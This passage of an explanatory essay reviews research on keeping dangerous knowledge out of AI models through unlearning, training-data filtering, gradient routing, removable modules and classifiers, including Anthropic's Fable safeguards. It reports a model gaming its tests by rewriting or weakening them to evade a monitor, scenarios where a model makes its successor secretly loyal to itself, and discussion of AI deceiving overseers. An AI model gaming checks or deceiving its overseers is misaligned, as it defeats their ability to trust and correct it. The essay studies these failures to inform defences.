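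In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on information about 200 invented authors, then tried to remove what the models had learned about ten of them. They scored answers by word overlap with the correct answer. With Llama 3.1, negative preference optimization (NPO) lowered the score for the ten authors by 22.8 points, from 49.8% to 27.0%, but also lowered the score for authors the model was supposed to remember by 15.8 points, from 50.2% to 34.4%. A gentler method lowered the scores by only 6.3 and 1.5 points, respectively.

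Because the authors are invented, their biographies are separate, and a model retrained without the ten would still know the other 190. Almost all of the 15.8-point loss was therefore avoidable, and it comes from how NPO changes the model rather than from forgetting in general. In a field like virology, where the facts overlap, there is a further loss that better methods can't remove.

Unlearning is also less effective in an agent that can consult other sources. When Lin and colleagues gave the models a store of saved notes, scores on the forget set rose for five of the six unlearned models, in one case from 16.8% to 30.1%. They conclude that memory can restore forgotten answers. But some of the rise may only reflect better wording, because they also say the store has no record of the author in their main example.

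### Aiming at the boundary

One way to handle entanglement is to explicitly protect the harmless side of the boundary. Ronchetti's method, from October 2026, starts with 2,595 pairs of questions, each made up of a dangerous question and a harmless one from the same field. It runs harmless questions through the model, records the states that enter certain layers, and finds the directions that account for 95% of the size of those states. In the last quarter of the layers, these directions take up only 8% of the dimensions on average, which leaves plenty of room for changes.

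If the columns of V are the protected directions, the method allows only weight changes of the form ΔW(I − VVᵀ). Such a change has no effect on any state h that lies entirely within the protected directions, because (I − VVᵀ)h = 0. Training under this constraint makes the model worse at predicting hazardous text. Ronchetti tested four small models.

| Model | Dangerous requests it complied with | WMDP cybersecurity score | MMLU score |
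|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

Qwen's behaviour improved greatly with few side effects, but the model still has the knowledge. The method mainly strengthened Qwen's existing tendency to refuse, and it did not improve SmolLM3, which almost never refused before. Only Granite's WMDP score fell much, and its general knowledge score fell twice as far.

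The models still complied with nearly all the harmless requests, but this is limited evidence because Ronchetti counted whether a model answered, not whether the answer was right. A version without the protected directions also showed no loss on this measure, so we can't use it to judge how much the protection helped.

Ronchetti also trained the unlearned Qwen model on further hazardous text. Its WMDP score did not recover in 100 steps, while the version without protection took 30 steps to regain half of what it had lost. But the method had lowered the score by only about 1.2 percentage points, or 23 of 1,987 questions, and Ronchetti names this narrow margin as a limitation.

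### Forgetting narrowly

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, July 2026) argues that much of the damage comes from never telling the model where the boundary is between what to forget and what to keep. A developer can list the facts to forget, but the model has to forget them however somebody asks. Nobody can list the facts to keep, because they include everything else.

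The researchers chose four topics, including the Challenger space shuttle disaster, and wrote down 25 facts about each. They asked for each fact directly, in reverse (giving the fact and asking for the topic) and indirectly, without naming the topic. A fact counted as forgotten only if no version of any question revealed it. For the retain set, they wrote questions at 16 levels of distance from the topic, starting with other facts about the same shuttle. They also added questions that merely resembled the forbidden ones, such as one about the depth of the Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the ocean floor.

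Better training data alone helped substantially. When trained only on direct questions and related topics, one older method left 16% of the forbidden facts in the model and cut its retain score from 51.1% to 23.8%. With the fuller data, the same method left 4% of the facts and a retain score of 45.2%. RMU was the exception. It suppressed most direct answers, but the model still revealed every forbidden fact in response to some other question. After RMU training on the simpler data, the model reacted to any mention of "Challenger" but ignored the lowercase "challenger". The test is somewhat unfair to RMU, which was designed to blur a model's knowledge of a whole field rather than delete 25 facts.

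Peleg and colleagues also built JensUn++, a method that trains the model to refuse questions about the forbidden facts and to answer all others as the original model would. They used it to remove the four topics from a small Llama model, one after another.

| What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden facts that some question reveals | 95% | 3% |
| Questions closest to the topics | 44.0% | 38.7% |
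| Questions on related topics | 42.5% | 40.1% |
| Questions on more distant topics, unseen in training | 57.2% | 54.6% |
| MMLU | 58.0% | 57.8% |

This is a much better trade-off than NPO's in the agent study, although the tests differ. Some loss remains, and it is largest for knowledge close to what was removed, as expected if the two are entangled.

The unlearning also lasted through some further training. After the researchers removed the fourth topic, the model still revealed none of the facts from the first three. When they trained models further on the retain set, those unlearned with JensUn++ still revealed fewer forbidden facts than those unlearned with the other methods. Neither test involved training on the forbidden subject itself, so they provide little evidence about whether a determined person could recover the knowledge from an open-weight model. The method works by refusal,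 and the knowledge may well still be in the model. To be sure it is absent, a developer has to leave it out of the training data or confine it to a part of the model that can be removed.

The four topics are also easier to separate from related knowledge than virology is. Nobody needs the details of the Challenger disaster to answer questions about other shuttle flights, but a vaccine researcher does need to know how a virus enters cells. Narrow forgetting could still help in virology if experts can list facts that matter for weapons but hardly at all for medicine. That list would be dangerous, though, and a capable model might work out some of the missing facts from those it kept. More precise unlearning doesn't help with facts that both weapons and medicine require, because removing them for one use removes them for the other.

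## Leaving knowledge out of training

A developer can leave knowledge out of a model's training instead of removing it from the finished model. This makes mistakes more expensive to fix, but the protection lasts longer, which matters most for open-weight models.

### How filtering works

The training data of a language model contain hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and co-authors filtered such a collection for hazardous biology in two stages:

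1. A program searches each document for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". A language model had compiled the list from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of documents don't contain enough of these terms to raise suspicion, and they go straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier reads the other 8% and removes those that probably contain hazardous knowledge.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing that training required. The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist had flagged. For a milder version, they used the classifier in the last phase of training, which restored nearly half of the flagged documents. They replaced the removed documents with other text so that all the models trained on the same amount.

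The filtered models scored no better than chance on WMDP's biology questions when the prompt didn't list possible answers. When it did, they scored worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles internal states much as RMU does. Filtering had no visible effect on general knowledge, common sense or reading.

These tests give little evidence about how filtering affects vaccine research. The general knowledge score left out biology, and a separate score for harmless biology left out virology and medical genetics because both overlap too much with WMDP. That was reasonable for testing whether the filter preserves knowledge of unrelated subjects. But useful and dangerous knowledge are most closely coupled in virology, and a filter that drops papers on pathogens presumably does a lot of damage to a model's knowledge of that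 field.

Filtering worked best against people who train a model further. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on about 300 million tokens of the hazardous documents. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after the original training. Circuit breaking failed quickly even when the further training used harmless Wikipedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models.

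The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the need for computing power won't stop anyone. The need for data might, because making the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. An attacker who already has such material may not need the model much.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use a fact that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. An agent with web search could find such a text itself, but then the user could probably have found it too.

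Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both trained a model further and gave it the abstracts. They also tried teaching models false facts about hazardous biology, but this often raised the models' scores on the test. They suspect the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

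The same weakness is useful when a model stays on its developer's computers. The developer can leave the knowledge out of the model and give trusted users access to it by connecting the model to a database of dual-use papers only for their requests. This is probably an imperfect substitute, since a model that wasn't trained on a field has to work from the few documents in its prompt, while an expert's judgement draws on thousands.

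### Hacking skill and coding skill

*Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small part of the training data. Hacking is harder to filter out because much of it is ordinary programming skill put to another use.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried leaving hacking knowledge out of training with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from October 2026. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between the initial training and the final tuning, and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed. The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

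It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results for several models:

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
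| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the model would have gained 57.2 percentage points over its predecessor. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model fails twice as often as the uncut one, but it still solves four in five tasks.

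The obvious explanation is that skill at exploiting flaws can't be separated from skill at programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does to memory, write a program, see why it fails and try again. A good programmer does all of this when fixing a bug. Kimi K3.1 Pro is very good at programming, with a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

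The experiment doesn't prove this, however. Moonshot removed security material from the later stages of training, and the model had probably read a great deal about hacking before then. Some material may also have slipped past the filter. The test supplied the source code and a hint, so it measured skill more than knowledge, much like the questions with abstracts. Filtering might have hurt performance more if the model had needed to find the flaw unaided. The result does show that a developer can't make a strong coding model harmless by removing obvious security data from the later stages of training.

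It would help to know how the cuts affected legitimate work. The uncut version's score on ordinary coding would show whether they affected programmers in general, and a test of finding and repairing flaws would show how much they hindered defenders. If the model's ability to patch flaws fell as much as its ability to exploit them, the safeguard hindered defenders as much as attackers.

Moonshot defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. It doesn't want open models to extend what attackers can do, and according to Maier, it ranks K3.1 Pro behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also wants defenders to have the model, for instance to check old code that rarely gets a security review. The argument is fair for knowledge that is already available, but K3.1 Pro lacks the monitoring and classifiers that come with closed models.

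Anthropic also experimented with selectively reducing cyber skills in Claude Opus 4.7. The effect is hard to judge from the finished model alone, because a low hacking score may only mean that the model is weaker overall. Measuring it requires a comparison like Moonshot's, with a version that differs only in the safeguard, and ideally coding scores for both versions.

### Genome models without human viruses

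Training data is easier to filter when it consists of DNA instead of text. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from all the main branches of life, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. This excluded every virus that infects human cells. Databases list most viral genomes together with the host, so the developers didn't need a classifier to guess which sequences were dangerous. The resulting model predicted the sequences of the excluded viruses poorly.

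The filter left viruses that infect bacteria in the training data, and researchers have used models of this family to design new viruses of this kind, which might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't. But it excluded adeno-associated viruses, which infect people without causing any known disease and which doctors use to carry genes into patients' cells. A developer who wanted to help gene therapy could put these back, since they are fairly easy to distinguish from dangerous viruses, though it is much harder to distinguish a vaccine strain from the pathogen it came from.

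The filter is also weak protection for an open model. The missing genomes are free to download from public databases, so an attacker doesn't have to spend $200,000 on data. Other researchers restored part of the ability by training Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans.

### Collecting knowledge in a removable part

Text has no such labels, so filters make many mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* finds 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. For every 44 hazardous documents the filter removes, it also removes 56 harmless ones. A looser filter would remove fewer harmless documents but let more hazardous ones through.

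*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method that makes such mistakes less harmful. In ordinary training, every document can change every weight in the network, but gradient routing lets chosen documents change only chosen weights. If all the dangerous documents change the same small group of weights, the developer can delete that group afterwards and keep the rest.

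Shilov and colleagues' version handles three kinds of data differently:

| Label | What happens in training |
|---|---|
| Dangerous | The document changes only the removable weights |
| Harmless | The removable weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them |
| Uncertain | The document can change all the weights |

This method handles uncertain documents better than filtering does. Once the removable weights begin to specialise in a subject, they respond most strongly to any text about it, labelled or not, so training changes them most. They therefore absorb much of the knowledge in dangerous documents that nobody identified.

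To measure this, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable weights, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. With a filter, the model would have learned Spanish from all 144 million tokens. The leak also shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

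Spanish is easy to tell from English, so the researchers also tried a subject that overlaps with others. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and routed the biology articles to a small set of weights. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (a weak filter) and another that also lacked medicine, chemistry and the environment (a strict filter). The routed model was worse at biology than either. In the neighbouring subjects it did better than the strictly filtered model but worse than the weakly filtered one. It had learned something from articles on medicine while picking up less of the biology in them.

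Filtering took about 5% more computing to reach the same general performance. The missing biology knowledge was also hard to restore. The table shows how much further training on a mix of biology and other text each model needed to match an unfiltered model in biology.

| Method | Training steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
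| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Gradient routing | 350 | 92 million |

All these models are tiny by current standards. They are too small for a test to detect any dangerous ability, so Shilov and colleagues measured how well the models predict text.

### One model with and without the knowledge

Deleting the weights is optional. A developer can keep them for some users and switch them off for others, so one round of training yields two models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend this to several subjects. They add a small module for each subject to every layer of the network. If h is the input to a layer, E₁ is the core of the layer and E₂ to E_N are the modules, the output is

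E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h),

where each m is 1 if the operator has switched the module on and 0 otherwise. Text about virology always updates the virology module, and it updates the core only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment. Raising this share makes the model better at virology but leaves more virology behind when the module is off. The developer therefore still has a dial between safety and usefulness.

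Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. With one module on and the rest off, the model performed about as well in each subject as a separate model trained on filtered data. Producing the five versions they compared by filtering the data would have taken five training runs. The four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and a module worked equally well whether the others were on or off.

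To measure what a model has lost, Roland and colleagues find how far through its training an ordinary model was when it predicted the same text equally well. They call this the compute ratio. In a trial with children's stories, the ratio for one topic was 0.61 with that topic's module off, compared with 0.65 for a filtered model. Even perfect filtering leaves a high ratio, because most of what helps a model predict a story is general English, which it is supposed to keep. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the results of Roland and colleagues' method stayed close to those of filtering throughout.

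The modules' advantage over filtering appeared when labels were missing. With half the training data unlabelled, the average ratio for the removed subjects was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with modules. Another method, which trains a core model without the dangerous subjects and then adds a small adapter for each, also had a ratio of 0.85, although it had matched the modules when every document was labelled.

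Modules suit a developer who wants to serve virologists and the general public with one model, if the developer can reliably decide who gets which module. They also suit open-weight models, because the developer can delete the dangerous modules before release. Neither use completely solves the vaccine researcher's problem. Her module contains the facts an attacker wants, so the safeguard depends on giving it to the right people. Anyone with only the core model loses whatever harmless biology ended up in the module. Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible with any method when useful and dangerous abilities overlap heavily. They also haven't tested how well the separation holds up after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

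### Routing bad behaviour

The same technique can remove a habit a model learns during reinforcement learning. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used a number puzzle in which the model had to write both a solution and the test that checks it. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes or, more subtly, by deleting the rule that each number may appear only once. A monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

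Penalising the cheating that the monitor caught taught the model to switch from the first trick to the second, which it used in about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the cheating had stopped. Ward and colleagues instead left the reward unchanged and let flagged attempts change only a removable set of neurons. The model kept cheating in the obvious way during training, in up to 38% of attempts, because it gained nothing by hiding. When they deleted the removable neurons, cheating of all kinds fell almost to zero. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model's success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When they trained the same neurons without using the monitor and then deleted them, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

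An imperfect monitor did less harm here because routing changes only where the model stores what it learns from cheating, whereas a penalty changes the reward for cheating. The method would probably do worse if the monitor never caught the model's most common way of cheating, since nothing would then steer that behaviour into the removable neurons.

### Systems that know nothing about people

Some researchers have proposed leaving out a much larger subject, human beings. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) use the term "human model" for whatever a system has learned about people's preferences, thinking or behaviour. Much safety research depends on such models. People can't write down everything they value, so the system is supposed to learn it from what they say, do and approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant advise caution about this and want researchers to put more effort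 into designs that work without human models, while still working on designs that use them.

One argument for leaving knowledge about people out of training is that a system without it is less able to manipulate them. To deceive an overseer, a system has to predict what the overseer will notice and believe. A system that has learned only about molecules can't make such predictions, and may not know that an overseer exists. If its aims turn out to be wrong, it lacks the most direct way of getting people to help it.

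Another concern is that training a system to win people's approval can make their approval weaker evidence that its work is good. Suppose one system learns to produce bridge designs that engineers approve of, and another works from physics alone. An engineer's approval is good evidence that the second system's design is safe, because that system wasn't trained to win approval. It is weaker evidence for the first system's design, which may only look safe to engineers.

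In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a concrete version called "STEM AI". Developers would train a system in a sandbox, only on problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and keep it from modelling people. The hope is that the system could still be very capable, and that its discoveries would be valuable enough to make up for what it can't do.

The main objection is that a system without a model of people can't work out what they want. If asked to clear a lake of algae, it may choose a poison that also kills the fish, because it doesn't know that anyone cares about the fish. The operators would have to list everything that matters, while a system with a good model of people would at least have the information to notice an omission. Good's theorem supports the objection for a system with the right aims, but knowledge of people also makes a system with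 the wrong aims more dangerous.

It would also be hard to keep a capable system ignorant of how people think. Scientific papers are written to persuade other people, and even a collection of engineering problems shows what humans build and why. A user could also describe human psychology in a prompt, just as they can give a filtered model a biology abstract. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models seems difficult.

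One side worries that a system without a model of humans may do harm by misunderstanding its task, while the other worries that a system with such a model may do harm by misleading the people who check it. Which danger is greater depends largely on whether people can state the task completely. If they can, the system doesn't need to guess what they want, so leaving out the model of humans does little to make it less useful.

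| Task | Can a system do it without a model of people? |
|---|---|
| Prove a given theorem | Yes, and a proof checker can confirm the result |
| Find a molecule that binds to a given protein | Yes, from chemical and biological data |
| Decide whether a drug's side effects are acceptable | No, this depends on what patients value |
| Find a memory error in a program | Yes |
| Recognise a fraudulent email | No, the trick is aimed at a human reader |
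| Write software to an exact specification | Yes, but somebody who knows the users has to write the specification |
| Teach, negotiate or give advice | No |

The tasks that remain possible are mostly those whose results a machine or an experiment can check. They include some of the most valuable work in science, but exclude most of what people currently pay AI systems to do. Developers would also have to give up their best source of training data, the human writing that the leading models learn from, because nearly all of it contains knowledge of people. Neither a filter nor a removable module could isolate that knowledge as Roland and colleagues isolated virology, which made up well under 1% of their data. The system would have to be a separate, specialised tool, so the proposal is reasonable for a laboratory that wants help with proofs or proteins but not for a company that sells an assistant.

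### Writing about misbehaving AI

A less drastic proposal is to remove only what people have written about AI. Training data include many novels, articles and research papers in which AI systems deceive their makers or seize power. A model trained on them that then learns it is an AI might behave the same way.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One version learned from ordinary data. For another, the researchers removed most text about AI, along with text about sinister non-human minds in fiction, about 9% of the data in total. The last two learned from ordinary data plus millions of invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One version's documents described AI systems misbehaving in difficult situations, and the other's described them behaving well.

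The researchers then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, a model designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Some scenarios came from articles and were also the basis for the invented documents. Others came from textbooks and had no matching invented documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

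| Training data | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI from the training data reduced misaligned behavior, but adding good examples reduced it far more. Doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. The difference largely persisted after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary data still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples.

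Developers don't have to repeat the whole training to get most of this benefit. When Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in the final 1% of the raw model's training, the finished assistant chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% with the examples included throughout. Ability fell slightly, from an average of 49% on seven standard tests with ordinary data to 48% with AI text removed and between 45% and 47% with good examples added. The researchers did only one run of each kind, so differences this small may be chance.

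The size of the improvement deserves some caution because, for each scenario from the articles, the model had seen thousands of documents in which an AI made the right choice in a similar situation. The textbook scenarios show that it learned more than those particular answers, but it may partly have learned to recognise which of two options sounds responsible. An agent at work has to notice by itself that it faces such a choice. Models of this size can't work as agents, so the experiment couldn't test whether they would notice.

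Tice and colleagues point out that many of their documents show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, which may explain why good examples do more than removing bad ones. A model that has read nothing about AI in such situations has no bad example to follow, but it doesn't know what the danger is either. Earlier results on offensive text fit this explanation. *Deep Ignorance* discusses two 2025 experiments in which models trained on data without toxic material were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving, even after safety training.

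O'Brien and colleagues therefore distinguish knowledge from tendencies. A model can't state the details of a laboratory procedure it never read about, so filtering can withhold that knowledge. Insulting somebody or lying requires no special facts, and the tendency to do so can come from almost anywhere in the data. Removing all writing about misaligned AI also removes material the model would need to help with safety research, and it improves the model less than a small number of good examples would.

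Some writing about AI does contain facts worth withholding. Tice and colleagues mention detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when it is being watched. A filter for these accounts could be narrow, because they are a tiny part of what people write about AI. A model trained without them would be less helpful to researchers who design such monitors, but those researchers could put the relevant papers in the prompt.

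## Filters on requests and answers

A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge in a model and use classifiers to control which answers reach users. A classifier is much easier to correct than training data. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's overly strict biology classifier within two months, without training a new model. Using classifiers this way works only while the model stays on the developer's computers.

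### Where a filter sits

A classifier in front of the model reads the request and can stop it before the model does any work. Many requests reveal little by themselves. "Now do the same for the second file" could be part of a repair or part of an attack, so the classifier has to read the earlier conversation too. A classifier behind the model reads the answer the user would receive. But it may have to read much of that answer before it can judge whether the text is dangerous. The operator must then either hold the text back, which makes the system feel slow, or risk showing the user the beginning of a dangerous answer.

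Anthropic also looks inside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September version, describes a filter for cybersecurity with two stages:

1. A probe reads the model's internal states. It screens all traffic and picks out whatever seems related to cybersecurity.
2. A language model trained as a classifier reads only what the probe has picked out. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether the system blocks the exchange.

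Running a probe first and a classifier only on what it flags takes less computing than running the classifier on everything. If a good classifier needs a fifth as much computing as the model it guards, running it on all traffic would add 20%, but running it on the 5% that the probe passes on would add only 1%. Two stages can also block fewer harmless sessions. If the probe flags 5% of them and the classifier clears nine in ten of those, the system blocks only 0.5%. However, the classifier never checks what the probe misses. If each stage catches 99.5% of the malicious sessions that reach it, the system catches 99%.

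The operator also has to choose what happens after a block. The simplest choice is to refuse the request, but Fable passes most blocked requests to an older, weaker Claude model and tells the user. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like the weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. If the filter passes on an honest user's request by mistake, the user still gets an answer and loses only the difference in quality between the two models.

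### Why most flagged sessions are harmless

Most of the sessions that even a very accurate filter flags are harmless, because malicious sessions are rare. Suppose 100 sessions in a million are malicious, and a filter catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 99 malicious sessions and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one flagged session in 100 is malicious.

In general, if p is the share of sessions that are malicious, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless sessions it flags, the malicious share of flagged sessions is

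pc / [pc + (1 − p)f].

With p at 100 in a million and c at 99%, the result depends almost entirely on f.

| Harmless sessions flagged | Number of harmless sessions flagged | Malicious share of flagged sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 1 in 506 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 in 102 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 2 |

A flag is therefore poor grounds for closing somebody's account or calling the police, but it may be good grounds for a mild response. At a false positive rate of 1%, the filter interrupts 101 harmless sessions for every malicious one it stops. That is worthwhile if the good done by stopping a malicious session is more than 101 times the harm done by interrupting a harmless one. This condition is easy to meet for biological weapons but hard for rude jokes. Switching to a weaker model does less harm than refusing outright, so it justifies a stricter filter.

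Making a filter catch slightly more malicious sessions can make it interrupt many more harmless ones. A classifier usually gives each session a score, and the developer sets a threshold above which the system blocks the session. Suppose the scores of harmless and malicious sessions follow bell curves of the same width, far enough apart to produce the error rates of the filter in the example. To catch 99.9% of malicious sessions instead of 99%, the developer has to lower the threshold until the filter flags 5.9% of harmless sessions. In a million sessions, that stops about one more malicious session and interrupts about 49,000 more harmless ones. Only a better classifier, which moves the two curves further apart, can catch more malicious sessions while flagging fewer harmless ones.

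The average also doesn't show how unevenly the filter affects users. Suppose 1% of harmless sessions concern computer security, and the filter flags 90% of those but only 0.1% of the rest. Overall, it flags about 1% of harmless sessions. Most users would never notice the filter, but a security engineer would find the model almost useless.

These calculations assume that somebody knows how many sessions are malicious. That number is hard to measure, because the malicious sessions that a filter misses look like ordinary use.

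### The Fable safeguards from June to November

At launch, Fable 5 had classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic estimated that the classifiers sent users to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the other sessions, it considered Fable 5 effectively as good as Mythos 5, the version for approved users, which has fewer safeguards.

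In biology, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. With Fable 5, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, partly because it feared well-resourced attackers and partly because the new models were better at real scientific work. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of an adeno-associated virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained them for the task. This skill is useful for gene therapy, but Anthropic warned that it could also help somebody design a dangerous virus.

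Anthropic then revised the filters several times.

| Version | Main change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | Blocks most biology and many security requests | A weaker model answers in under 5% of sessions |
| Fable 5, August | A retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology requests go to a weaker model |
| Fable 5.1, September | Users may look for flaws in source code, and the security classifier is more precise | About 60% fewer security interventions per session in Claude Code, the coding agent |
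| Fable 5.2, November | Further reductions | About 55% fewer blocks overall, with 60% fewer in security and 40% fewer in biology |

The August version lets Fable 5 explain laboratory results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help doctors with clinical tasks. Anthropic admits that the model still isn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company defends the original, much broader filter by pointing out that building a better one first would have kept Fable 5 from everybody for weeks or months. On that comparison, everybody else gained and biologists lost little at first, because they wouldn't have had the model anyway. The argument weakens the longer a broad filter stays in place.

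The September figures come from *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blog's account of the launch. Anthropic made two changes at once, so we can't tell from the 60% how much the classifier improved. It made the classifier better at recognising harmless work such as secure coding, patching known flaws and responding to incidents, and it also changed the rules. Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code for any user, but it may not write exploits or look for flaws in binaries, the compiled form in which most commercial software reaches its users.

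Anthropic tested both Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, and Opus 5, which any user can already use to look for flaws in source code. Comparing the two models shows why it makes sense to draw a line between finding flaws and exploiting them.

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding some memory flaw in open-source software (share of trials) | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gaining full control of a program's execution through such a flaw (number of targets) | 4 | 17 |
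| Turning known Firefox crashes into working exploits (share of trials) | 52.4% | 98.0% |

Fable 5.1 was no better than Opus 5 at finding flaws, so blocking it from finding them would have deprived defenders of a useful tool while withholding almost nothing from attackers. It was much better at writing exploits, so the filter on exploits withholds something attackers couldn't already get from Opus 5. In general, filters should be strictest where a new model adds most to what is already available.

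The November models fit the rule less well. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports a test with 1,829 previously published flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 without its safeguards found 81.3%, a difference of about 150 flaws. On this test, at least, the newest model is also better at finding flaws. Allowing everybody to search source code may still be right, because defenders can fix what they find, but it now gives attackers some extra help.

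The filter treats source code and binaries differently because a company that writes software has its source code, while an attacker often has only the compiled product. Anthropic says that searching binaries is more commonly an offensive technique but accepts that some people have innocent reasons for it. For example, a hospital that wants to check a supplier's equipment may have only the binary. A rule based on file type can't make an exception for the hospital, so legitimate users outside Anthropic's verification programmes still lose help they need.

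Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to test its defences), the writing of exploits and most biology research. If the reductions compound, security blocks have fallen to about 16% of their level before September, and biology blocks to about 9% of their June level. These figures are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and in different months. In July it also added a classifier that interrupted ordinary coding more often.

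Fewer blocks are an improvement only if the filter still catches the dangerous requests. There is some evidence that Fable 5.1's classifiers do. They caught practically everything in Anthropic's own collection of harmful security requests, and Anthropic found no evidence of a critical bypass. However, a test on which a filter gets full marks can't show whether the next version is slightly better or worse. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic considers the safeguards of Fable 5.2 as robust as those of 5.1. To support this, the company would need a harder test that both versions sometimes fail.

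Anthropic also offers the stronger model's findings without direct access to the model. Claude Security, available to any customer on the enterprise plan, uses Mythos to scan a company's code for flaws and suggest patches, which a person then reviews. The customer gets the repair, which is mostly harmless, but can't ask Mythos for an exploit. For companies that want their own code repaired, this separates the useful result from the dangerous one better than a filter on open-ended conversation does. Claude Security doesn't help an engineer who has to prove that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it.

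### One model under two filters

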